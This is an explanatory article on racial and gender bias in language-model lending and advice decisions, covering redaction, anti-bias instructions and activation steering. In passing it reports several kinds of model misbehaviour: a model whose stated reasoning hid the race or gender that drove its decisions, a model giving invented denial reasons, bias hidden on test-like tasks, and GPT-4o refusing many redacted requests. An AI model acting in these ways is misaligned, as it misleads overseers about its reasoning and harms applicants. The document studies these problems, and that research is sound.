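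A higher relevance score may help someone find a cheap loan, but it could also expose them to more advertisements for expensive ones.

### When a difference is justified

A lender has little reason to change a decision because of an applicant's race, but financial advice should fit the person, and some facts about people are related to demographic groups. Prabhune and colleagues' definition of bias excludes questions whose answers should depend on gender, and they acknowledge that deciding which questions those are is subjective.

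At 65, women can expect to live another 21.2 years and men another 18.7, according to official UK figures cited by Evidence Investor. If a 65-year-old has £200,000 that grows only with inflation, spreading it over those periods gives about £9,400 a year for a woman and £10,700 for a man. An invariance test would correctly detect that gender changed the answer, but it would be wrong to treat the whole difference as unfair. Still, the averages are a poor basis for a personal plan, since many people live much longer. A good adviser would ask about health and allow for a long life whatever the client's gender.

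Models recommend fewer shares to women than to men. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that researchers in the GPT-5.2 study could not tell whether this gap came from bias or from reasonable assumptions about lifespan or risk aversion. But women's longer average lifespan does not easily explain the gap, because advisers usually recommend more shares when money has longer to grow.

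Many Muslims believe that their religion forbids paying or receiving interest. If a user says they are Muslim and asks how to buy a home, a helpful answer might mention interest-free finance. A test that changed "Muslim" to "Christian" would flag the difference in answers. That flag would be misleading if the model offered the option alongside ordinary mortgages, but correct if the model assumed that every Muslim wanted such a product and left out cheaper ones. A more useful test would state in both versions that the user wants to avoid interest. Any remaining difference in the products or costs would then be hard to justify.

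Financial advice can also differ by caste. Mahajan found that GPT-4o mentioned government schemes in 34% of answers for the General category and 74% for Scheduled Tribes. Some Indian schemes are reserved for disadvantaged castes, so giving everyone identical advice could leave out help that a person qualifies for. But eligibility would not explain why the model also projected smaller gains for Scheduled Tribes.

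Suppose employers pay men 1,000,000 rupees and equally qualified women 900,000 for the same job. If a woman asks a model what she is likely to be offered, 900,000 is an accurate forecast. An invariance test would flag this answer because it differs from the answer for a man, but the test could not show whether it was accurate. Checking that requires wage data for comparable workers. A national average would not be enough, because it also reflects differences in jobs and hours, which the prompt may already hold constant.

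If she asks how much to request, the test should flag an answer of 900,000, because employers' past underpayment is no reason for her to ask for less than an equally qualified man. Nair and colleagues point out that a suggested number can anchor later decisions, so an accurate forecast used as a target could help preserve the gap. The model could give her the same target as a man and separately warn her that employers often offer women less.

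In all three cases, the group is a rough substitute for something the model could learn about the individual. *Unintended Discrimination in Financial Advice*, by Eyting, Hett and colleagues, found that human advisers make the same mistake, relying too much on group stereotypes and too little on clients' own attitudes to risk. Testers can separate personalisation from stereotyping by adding the missing facts to both prompts. If a model still recommends fewer shares to a woman than to a man when both prompts give the same health, income, plans and willingness to accept losses, those facts cannot explain the difference.

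## Hiding a characteristic or telling the model to ignore it

A lender that pays to use a developer's language model usually cannot retrain it or change its internal workings, but it controls the prompt. The lender can leave the applicant's race, name and address out of the prompt, or include them and add an anti-bias instruction, a sentence telling the model to decide without bias or to ignore a characteristic.

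### Removing race and names

Bowen and colleagues tested the effect of withholding race from the prompt, using 1,000 approved loans from 2022 with each borrower's real race and credit score. When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested interest rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers on average. After controls for credit risk, the gap was 5.5 basis points, too small to distinguish from zero. When the prompt stated race, the average gap was 68 basis points, and a significant part of it remained after the same controls. Black and white borrowers in the sample fell behind on payments at similar rates, so the race label added bias but no useful information.

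Evidence on removing names comes from hiring. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 Japanese résumés under male and female names. The models rated the female-named versions 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of this difference, while telling the models to disregard name and gender did not meaningfully change it. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the redacted requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. A lender would need to check that its own placeholder does not cause refusals.

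Redaction has to happen before the model reads the application. Christian and Mazor (2026, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*) tested GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on 65 yes-or-no decisions, including loan approvals, varying the person's race and gender. In one condition, the models received the full description, then a redacted copy in the same conversation with a request to consider only the copy. Their answers no longer favoured any group on average, but were further from the answers to a prompt that never mentioned race or gender than were their answers to the full description alone.

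The successful method was to send the redacted description to a fresh copy of the model and show that copy's answer to the first copy, which usually adopted it. The models were less reliable when they redacted the descriptions themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the requests it wrote to its copy, and Qwen did so in 78%.

### Proxies that survive redaction

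An application without a name or address can still reveal the applicant's ethnicity or gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 versions of 100 neutral résumés by adding languages, hobbies and volunteer work associated with four ethnic groups and two genders in Singapore. Models identified ethnicity and gender accurately from these details, and favoured the versions associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, signalled race through the applicant's college, such as Howard, a historically Black university. A bank statement could reveal just as much through donations, shops or money transfers.

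Lenders often look for proxies by measuring how strongly each item correlates with a protected characteristic. This can miss an item that reveals little about most people but a great deal about a few. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes checking the most revealing value of each item instead. Sharma, who works at the lending platform Upstart, flags an item if, for any of its values, the share of people who belong to the group reaches a threshold T:

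T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. The lender chooses B, the number of times more common a value must be inside the group than outside it to count as revealing. If B is 10 and the group makes up 10% of applicants, the threshold is 1 / 1.9, or 53%, so the lender would flag occupation as a proxy if 60% of the applicants in one occupation belonged to the group. With the same B, the threshold is 91% for a group that makes up half of all applicants.

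The threshold varies because a fixed one would protect small groups less. To reach a fixed threshold of 95%, a value would have to be 19 times as common inside a group as outside it if the group makes up half of applicants, but about 614 times as common if the group makes up 3%.

Sharma's test examines one item at a time, so it cannot detect when several harmless-looking items together reveal race. This is a serious limitation for language models, which read the whole application at once.

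### What redaction costs

Removing every proxy would also remove information needed to make the decision. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes this problem in criminal justice, where some prosecutors read police reports with racial cues removed before deciding on charges. Even the type of alleged crime can correlate with race, but a prosecutor cannot decide without it.

A lending model may need a property's address to assess its value and flood risk. A model that checks whether payroll deposits match the applicant's stated employer needs the names on the bank statement. Giving each name its own code and using it throughout the documents would preserve those matches, but the model could no longer tell whether a code stood for a company or a relative.

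A lender can sometimes make an item less precise instead of deleting it. Length of credit history helps to predict repayment but also reveals age. Sharma suggests trimming it, which could mean recording any history over 15 years as 15. For less obvious cases, Sharma trains a separate model to correct the revealing number using the applicant's other information. This model needs each person's demographic group during training but not when the lender makes a decision. In tests on invented and public data, predictions were better with the corrected items than without them. The method adjusts numbers, so a lender could apply it to figures in a prompt but not to a paragraph of text.

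Withholding the characteristic itself can also disadvantage a group. Coots and colleagues studied a lending platform where underwriting that ignored gender overestimated women's risk. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for loans to men, which suggests that women were paying too much.

### The instruction to "use no bias"

In Experiment 6, Bowen and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the 6,000 applications from Experiment 1 again, with the applicant's race still stated. Before each of the two questions, they added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision". The approval gap of 8.5 percentage points disappeared, both overall and at every credit score. The interest rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points.

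The gaps narrowed because the model's recommendations became more favorable to Black applicants without becoming less favorable to white applicants. White applicants' approval rate did not change significantly. Suggested interest rates fell by about 32 basis points for Black applicants and about 11 basis points for white applicants.

A more legalistic sentence, telling the model to comply with "the Fair Lending Act and ECOA", was less effective, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap. Neither of the two main federal lending statutes is called the Fair Lending Act, so a sentence that named the statutes correctly might have worked better.

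These are the most encouraging results for instructions in lending, but they come from one 2024 model and from prompts with an explicit race label, which a lender could delete. Bowen and colleagues did not try the instruction on names or cities, which are harder to remove. Cook and Kazinnik compare this kind of instruction to asking a supplier for "defect-free" products without inspecting how it makes them.

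### Anthropic's 2023 study of Claude 2.0

Instructions had already worked on an earlier model that was biased largely in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, from mortgages and credit limits to visas and scholarships. They varied the person's age, gender and race to make 9,450 questions, each worded so that "yes" was the favourable answer.

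Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer "yes" for women, non-binary people and non-white people than for white men, and less likely for people over 60. The differences by race and for non-binary people were smaller when names, rather than explicit labels, signalled identity.

The researchers measured bias as the difference in the log odds of a "yes" between each profile and that of a 60-year-old white man. On this scale, a score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Two of the best instructions lowered the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only 54%. In one, the researchers told the model that discrimination was illegal. In the other, they said that the personal details were there because of a technical quirk and asked the model to imagine the profile without them. Both instructions reduced the bias in favour of some groups as well as the bias against older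 people.

Tamkin and colleagues point out that a model could also eliminate bias by giving everyone the same answer. To check for this, they compared the answers with and without each instruction and found a correlation of about 92% for these two instructions, which rules out identical answers for everyone. But a correlation can stay high even if every answer becomes more lenient, and the original answers used for comparison were biased.

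### Instructions about neighbourhoods

Agarwal and colleagues tested three longer instructions on their pairs of mortgage applications, which differed only in neighbourhood details:

- The ECOA instruction asked for fair decisions that comply with the act and prohibited discrimination based on race, colour, national origin or any other protected characteristic.
- The exclusion instruction told the model to use only the application's financial details. It said that the neighbourhood's demographic make-up, including its minority percentage, must not affect the decision or the reasons.
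- The examiner instruction gave the model the role of a fair lending compliance examiner and warned that letting neighbourhood demographics influence a decision would be illegal proxy discrimination.

The table shows how many percentage points higher the denial rate was for the minority-area versions, averaged over the 15 comparisons for each model.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
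|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| ECOA | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Exclusion | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The exclusion instruction did best overall, more than halving the gap for Llama-3.1-8B. No instruction reduced the gap for all four models, and the examiner instruction increased it for three. Small changes, such as Qwen's rise from 4.1 to 4.6, may mean little, because the averages count a comparison based on 44 pairs as much as one based on 1,690.

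The instructions also changed the reasons for denial. Without an instruction, the models cited the catch-all reason "other" significantly more often for minority areas in 20 of the 60 comparisons (15 per model). This rose to 35 with the ECOA instruction and 29 with the examiner instruction. For Black areas of Illinois, the ECOA instruction led Qwen to give fewer reasons per denial for the minority-area version than for the white-area version (4.39 compared with 5.21), but it cited "other" in 68.1% of the minority-area denials and 41.7% of the white-area ones.

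Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models may become less specific when a fairness instruction warns broadly about discrimination. This fits the results better than another possible explanation, that the neighbourhood still pushes the model towards denial and "other" is the only reason left once the instruction has ruled out the real one. If that were so, the count should have been high under the exclusion instruction, which prohibits neighbourhood-based reasons most directly, but it fell to 15.

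Even the exclusion instruction had a side effect, leading Llama-3.1-8B to cite credit history more often for minority areas in 10 of its 15 comparisons, up from none, although the prompt contained no credit history. A lender that tracked only the denial gap would see a large improvement and miss the invented reason.

### Why the results conflict

Model size is one possible explanation. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) found that models began to reduce bias on request at about 22 billion parameters. The four models in the neighbourhood study have 7 or 8 billion, and GPT-4 Turbo is probably far larger. But *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) put the threshold at 3.8 billion, which all four exceed.

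Larger and newer models do not follow these instructions reliably either. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave the instruction that failed in their hiring test to models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Large models can also overcorrect. In a law school admissions task, Ganguli and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter model favoured white students over Black students by 3 percentage points. When the researchers told it not to rely on race and had it reason before answering, it favoured Black students by 7 points.

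The kind of information in the prompt probably matters too. In Bowen and colleagues' test, a single labelled line stated the applicant's race, so it was clear what the model should disregard. The ECOA instruction prohibited racial discrimination, but the prompt gave only a neighbourhood's minority percentage, so the model had to connect that figure to race. The exclusion instruction named the percentage, which may be why it worked better for Llama-3.1-8B. Explicitly identifying what to ignore is not always enough, though, since the hiring instruction told models to disregard the name.

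Agarwal and colleagues suggest that an instruction might also increase bias by drawing attention to the characteristic. The larger gaps under the examiner instruction are consistent with this. However, the exclusion instruction describes the neighbourhood's demographics in the most detail and reduced the gaps the most, which is evidence against this as a general explanation.

The format of the prompts may also have contributed. Agarwal and colleagues used one chat format for all four models instead of the format each was trained on. This could have weakened the instructions, which they placed in the system message, the part of a prompt that sets general rules. None of these studies ran the clearest test between these explanations, which would be to give the same model both wordings, once with race stated and once with only neighbourhood data.

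### Smaller gaps and better decisions

A gap between groups can close because the model approves or rejects almost everyone. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports both outcomes in two small models. The paper's bias score runs from 0, when an applicant's race never changes the decision, to 50. In a hiring task, Google's Gemma 2B accepted 64% of applicants and scored 8.6. Telling it not to discriminate raised the score to 20.3. Telling it that ignoring demographics was "very important" lowered the score to zero, but only because the model then rejected everyone. In a university admissions task, the same "very important" instruction made Meta's Llama 3.2 3B accept everyone.

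Bowen and colleagues' result does not have this problem. With the instruction, GPT-4 Turbo still gave lower interest rates to people with higher credit scores, and the effect was nearly as strong as without it. The neighbourhood study is harder to judge because it reports overall denial rates only for the prompt without an instruction. Llama-3.1-8B's gap could have fallen because its decisions became more even-handed or because it approved or denied more applications overall.

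Christian and Mazor used a stricter standard. They measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave when the prompt left out race and gender. The table shows the average distance in log odds.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

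The instructions reduced some average differences between groups, but every instruction moved individual answers further from those the model gave when the characteristics were redacted. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men without any instruction, but favoured women by a larger margin when asked to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race and gender. The distances from the redacted answers do not show how many decisions changed, because an answer that is almost certainly "yes" can move far in log odds and remain "yes".

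The last instruction in the table closely resembles the one that worked well on Claude 2.0 in Tamkin and colleagues' study, from which Christian and Mazor adapted their scenarios. The different conclusions may therefore arise partly because Tamkin and colleagues compared the new answers with the model's original ones, while Christian and Mazor compared them with answers to a redacted prompt.

A lender can run the stricter test whenever it can redact the application, but it could then usually give the model the redacted version instead of telling it to ignore the characteristic. Instructions would be most useful for details that the model needs to see, such as a property's location or the names on a bank statement, but the evidence that they work is weakest for those details.

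## Changing how the model represents race and gender internally

Withholding information and adding instructions both change the prompt. A lender that runs an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, can also change the calculations between the prompt and the answer. In steering, researchers identify a direction in those calculations that corresponds to race or gender, and add or remove it each time the model runs. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged, so the lender can adjust the edit or switch it off.

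### Activations and layers

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates it in a series of steps, called layers. Google's Gemma 2B, one of the small models that Nguyen and Tan studied, has 18 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token. In each layer, one component brings in information from other tokens, another processes the result, and each adds its output to the activation (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026, *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*). By the last token of a loan application, the activation can hold information from the whole prompt, including the name and the credit score. The model uses this activation to choose between "approve" and "deny".

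Because each layer adds to a running total, a researcher can change the total after any layer and let the later layers run as usual.

An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so a point further along the direction for a concept represents it more strongly. To find a direction for race, researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in a signal of race, such as the name. They record the activation h for each prompt at one layer and average the differences:

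d = average of (h for the Black version − h for the white version)

Whatever the two prompts share cancels out, but Anderson and colleagues warn that the direction may still carry related information along with race. If the names in the prompts suggest social class as well as race, d will contain some of both.

### Three ways to edit an activation

The edits below use u, the direction d scaled to length 1. The dot product h · u, found by multiplying the matching entries of h and u and adding the results, measures how far the activation h lies along that direction.

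- **Adding a vector:** h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength and sign of the push.
- **Projecting out:** h′ = h − (h · u)u, which sets the position along the direction to zero.
- **Setting a neutral value:** h′ = h − (h · u − b)u, where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the activations average (5, 5) for the Black versions of some prompts and (2, 1) for the white versions. Then d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and u is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie at 7 and 2 along u, so b is 4.5. For one application, the activation is (6, 3) in the Black version and (3, −1) in the white version.

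| Edit | Black version | White version |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 3) | (3, −1) |
| Add −0.5d to both | (4.5, 1) | (1.5, −3) |
| Project out | (2.4, −1.8) | (2.4, −1.8) |
| Set to neutral value | (5.1, 1.8) | (5.1, 1.8) |

Adding the same vector to both versions leaves the difference between them unchanged. To close the gap this way, a researcher has to treat the groups differently, for example by subtracting d from the Black version only. The other two edits make the versions identical. Projecting out puts both at zero along u, outside the usual range of about 2 to 7, so later layers receive unfamiliar input. Using the neutral value keeps both inside that range.

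Real pairs do not all differ by exactly d, so some difference usually remains. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that adding a vector is less reliable when the differences between pairs point in inconsistent directions. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that only a narrow range of vector strengths works before the model's behaviour degrades.

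### Interest rates in five open models

Cook and Kazinnik applied steering to lending. They tested five open models current in July 2024, with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters. In a simple scenario, the prompt described a Black or white man with a given credit score who had walked into a bank for a loan. A richer scenario was a mortgage application that also gave his income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and debt-to-income ratio. They invented 197 applicants whose finances resembled those of real applicants from 2019, and asked the models what interest rate each should get.

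The table shows the results, in basis points, for prompts that stated the applicant's race. In the first two columns of figures, a positive number means a higher rate for the Black version. The last two columns show the average absolute gap in the richer scenario before and after steering.

| Model | Gap, simple scenario | Gap, richer scenario | Size before steering | Size after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
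| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 32.4 | 9.5 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 20 | 14 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 23.5 | 12.8 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 17.6 | 12.0 |

Adding financial detail did not reliably reduce the bias. It nearly eliminated the gap for the smaller Llama model, more than doubled it for the larger one, and reversed it for Command R. In the more detailed scenario, four of the five models had a gap larger than the 6.5 basis points Popick found among real mortgage borrowers after controlling for similar details.

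The models also reacted to a proxy for race. When Cook and Kazinnik replaced the stated race with the applicant's university, either Howard or Brigham Young, the Howard graduate paid 1 to 16 basis points more in the richer scenario. Brigham Young is Mormon as well as overwhelmingly white, so the comparison changes religion along with race.

Mistral's treatment of applicants also depended on the race it was assigned. In the simple scenario, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants when told it was a white loan officer, and 37 basis points less when told it was a Black one.

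Cook and Kazinnik wrote pairs of sentences about loan applicants that differed only in the word "Black" or "white". Their "control vector" is the first principal component of the differences between the paired activations, meaning the single direction that captures the most variation among them, rather than the average difference. They added this vector at each layer, tried strengths from −0.2 to 0.2, and kept the strength that left the smallest gap.

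This reduced the average size of the gap by 33% across all combinations of model, scenario and racial signal, and by about 70% in the best cases. The number of applicants whose rate depended on race usually fell too, but never to zero. It fell from 31 to 10 for the larger Llama model in the richer scenario, but rose from 58 to 72 for Mistral in the simple scenario with universities, even though the average gap shrank there.

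These figures are probably optimistic, because Cook and Kazinnik chose each strength using the same 197 applicants they report results for. The options included a strength of zero, so the procedure could not make the average gap worse. A lender would want to see the chosen strength work on new applications.

A bigger obstacle for a lender is that the researchers applied the vector to only one racial group's applications. A lender doing the same would need to know each applicant's race, and this would be disparate treatment, as separate cutoffs would be.

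The measure also counts a gap as closed no matter which group's rate changes. For the larger Llama model in the richer scenario, the best edit changed the white applicants' versions. Nearly all of that model's gap was higher rates for Black applicants, so closing it this way meant charging white applicants more. By contrast, in Bowen and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to "use no bias" lowered rates for both groups.

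Cook and Kazinnik write that steering did not impair the models' overall performance, but they report no test of general ability. Their graphs do show that Mistral's interest rates still followed the credit score after steering.

### The argument that instructions mask bias

Cook and Kazinnik argue that an instruction may mask a bias without correcting it. When they had Mistral set an interest rate, they found strong responses to race in some very early layers as well as in the last few. Naming Howard University or Brigham Young University produced opposite responses along the direction they had found using stated race. They conclude that race is built into how the model processes an application, so changing its final answer leaves the cause in place.

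This is a reasonable concern, but Cook and Kazinnik did not test whether an anti-bias instruction leaves the model's internal response to race in place. Their own method does not remove that response either. It adds a vector to one group's activations, which offsets the effect of race without deleting the information. For a lender, the more practical concern about masking is that an instruction that works on one prompt may fail on another.

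### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks studied that problem in hiring rather than lending in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

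With a simple prompt, the instructions appeared to work: the four open models had racial gaps below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared despite the same instructions. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta.

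All of these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of most of the lending results. Meta's description included language about diversity, but deleting it made little difference. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found the same pattern in other hiring tests, along with a penalty for disabled candidates, and traced it partly to the training that developers use to make models behave well. An edit aimed at race and gender would not necessarily reduce a penalty for disability.

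The bias did not show in the models' written explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then set race and gender to neutral values in four open models, at every layer and every token. They found the directions that represent race and gender using Tamkin and colleagues' invented decision scenarios, so testing on résumés also showed whether the edit would carry over to a new task. They divided each number in a direction by how much that number normally varies, so that a few highly variable numbers wouldn't dominate, and then normalized the direction's length.

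The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only signal of race was membership of a college alumni network, even though the direction was found using other signals. Because the edit moves every applicant's activations towards the same midpoint, it doesn't require knowing which group the model favours or which group an applicant belongs to. This makes it legally safer than changing one group's activations.

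The table shows two side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring prompts.

| Model | MMLU score before and after | Acceptance rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
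| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Setting the race and gender directions to a neutral value lowered the smaller Gemma-3 model's MMLU score by 3.7 points. Projecting the directions out damaged the Gemma-3 models far more and sometimes left them unable to give a valid answer, so Karvonen and Marks used the neutral value.

They attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this does not fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups entirely by raising the lower rate would lift the average by only 6 points. The edit probably also changed how strict the model was. A lender that saw approvals rise by that much would need to check the extra loans for risk, even if the gap between groups had disappeared.

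### Whether an edit works on other prompts

Other researchers have had less success carrying an edit from one task to another. Nguyen and Tan looked for a set of directions, called a subspace, instead of a single direction. They trained the subspace so that swapping the part of the activation within it between two applicants would change the decision the same way as swapping their names. For Gemma 2B, a subspace of 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the total, worked best.

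Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across applicants reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. A subspace found using university admissions also worked for hiring decisions. But rewording the admissions prompt, or stating race outright, could make the edit fail. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) similarly found that adding vectors had no obvious effect on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, although it did not test demographic bias.

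Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks did better. They used larger models, edited every layer, and drew their directions from a wide range of decisions, which may have captured race in a more general form. None of these studies tested the neutral-value edit on loan applications, but the hiring result is a good reason to do so.

### Equal approvals with different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. It approved about 27% under white names and about 27% under Black names, so it seemed to need no correction. They then measured the average difference between the model's activations for the paired applications at each of its 48 layers.

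The length of this difference grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the growth as the model amplifying a racial signal and the final drop as a safeguard. However, the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations both in the middle of the model and near the end, so much of the growth between those layers may reflect larger activations. The final drop could also come from rescaling, which models of this type apply to their activations before producing an answer.

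To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the model's activations for 100 applicant pairs. Adding 40 times the average difference in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the model's 32 approvals of white-named applicants into denials. Shifting the activations for approved Black-named applicants in the white direction had little effect, and neither direction turned many denials into approvals.

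The asymmetry varied by model. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering was most effective at reversing approvals for Black-named applicants. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced no reliable reversals because the model stopped giving coherent answers.

Differences between names associated with the same race were smaller and reversed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the effect does not come from just any change of name. But a smaller difference is still smaller after being multiplied by 40, which could also explain why it reversed fewer decisions, and Tripathy and Buckmann do not report a comparison with vectors of equal length. The same problem affects their finding that differences from late layers have an especially large effect when added to a middle layer, because those differences are longer to begin with.

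### Does encoding race make a model unfair?

These results do not establish that a model which encodes race but makes equal decisions is unfair. Information can be recoverable from a model's activations without the model using it, as *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) acknowledges of its own results. A model that reads names will represent different names differently, and names carry information about race.

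Amplification only partly addresses this objection. It shows that an activation difference associated with race can lead Gemma-3 to deny applications when enlarged, but not that it does so at its normal size. The matched-application test covers the normal size, because replacing a name changes the activations by the amount that name normally would, and Gemma-3 showed no significant racial gap in that test. The average difference is about 1% of an activation's size, so multiplying it by 40 adds a change about 40% as large as the activation itself, much larger than replacing a name would produce.

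Pushing activations that far can also produce misleading results. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes hidden pathways, parts of a model that are inactive on normal inputs but become active when a researcher edits the activations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested this by planting such pathways in language models. The method that Nguyen and Tan used to find their subspace often succeeded through the planted pathways, which accounted for 81% to 100% of its successes on one gender task. So an edit can change a decision in the expected way without revealing how the model normally makes it.

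Evidence that race affects how a model internally assesses a person would be more worrying than evidence that the model encodes race. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this effect in three small models. They built a direction for expertise from sentences written by supposed experts and novices, such as a claim to have studied a subject for years. Pushing activations towards the novice end cut the share of job candidates that Gemma-2 9B would hire from 78% to 53%, so the direction influences decisions.

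Changing a user's stated race or gender moved the models' expertise scores, even when the reading level of their answers hardly changed. The groups that scored highest varied by model, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the racial and gender differences were statistically significant. The design still suits lending well, because a tester could build a direction for creditworthiness and check whether changing only the applicant's name moves the applicant's score along it. The tester could use a consistent shift to choose which borderline applications to test, and the decisions on those would show whether anyone was treated unfairly.

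A model that makes equal decisions in one test may still be biased. The models Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until the prompt became more realistic.

### Suppression and removal

A model can make equal decisions because it has no internal associations with race or gender, or because it has them but doesn't act on them. The second case, suppression, is less dependable because the associations can resurface when circumstances change. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that safety training reduced stereotyped answers on tasks that looked like bias tests but left the underlying associations in place on other tasks.

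Instructions can at best suppress a bias, since they leave the model unchanged. Projecting out a direction and setting it to a neutral value go further by removing the difference between groups along that direction, but the model may not represent race along a single direction. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break activations into understandable parts, to search for individual features corresponding to race, and found none. In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), biased behaviour persisted after researchers reversed the sign of the neurons that responded most strongly to race and ethnicity. Karvonen and Marks describe their aim as neutralising the influence of race and gender on decisions, and do not claim complete removal.

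Removing all awareness of race could be harmful. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that safety training had made models less likely to interpret the words "black" and "white" as referring to race, and more likely to associate "black" with negative words. Steering Llama 3 8B towards the racial meaning reduced the share of these negative associations from 100% to 75%. A model used in lending may need some of this awareness, for example to recognise that an underwriter's note about an applicant's neighbourhood is a coded reference to race.

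## How preference optimisation works

Unlike steering, preference optimisation changes a model's parameters. It makes the model more likely to give answers people prefer, and a lender can apply it to an open model.

Suppose a borrower has $10,000 in savings, owes $8,000 on a credit card at 22% interest, and asks a model what to do with the money. The model writes two answers. Answer A recommends paying off the card and keeping the other $2,000 for emergencies. Answer B recommends putting the savings into a share fund and making minimum payments on the card. A rater picks answer A. The question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer make one training example, and developers collect thousands of them.

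### Turning choices into scores

A single choice shows which answer a rater liked more, but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, estimates the strength of preferences from many such choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

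Here exp(z) is e raised to the power z, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, a rater picks a with probability σ(1), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Chess ratings use essentially the same formula to predict who will win a game.

A reward model predicts scores for answers that nobody has rated. Developers often build one from a copy of the language model, with an added layer that outputs a single number. They train it to minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

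reward-model loss = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))

The logarithm is natural. If both answers have the same score, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. It falls to 0.313 if the preferred answer scores one point higher, and rises to 1.313 if the rejected one does.

The formula cannot distinguish hesitation from disagreement. If 70% of raters choose a, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.85, whether every rater found the choice difficult or two groups of raters held firm and opposite views.

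### The penalty for leaving the reference model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

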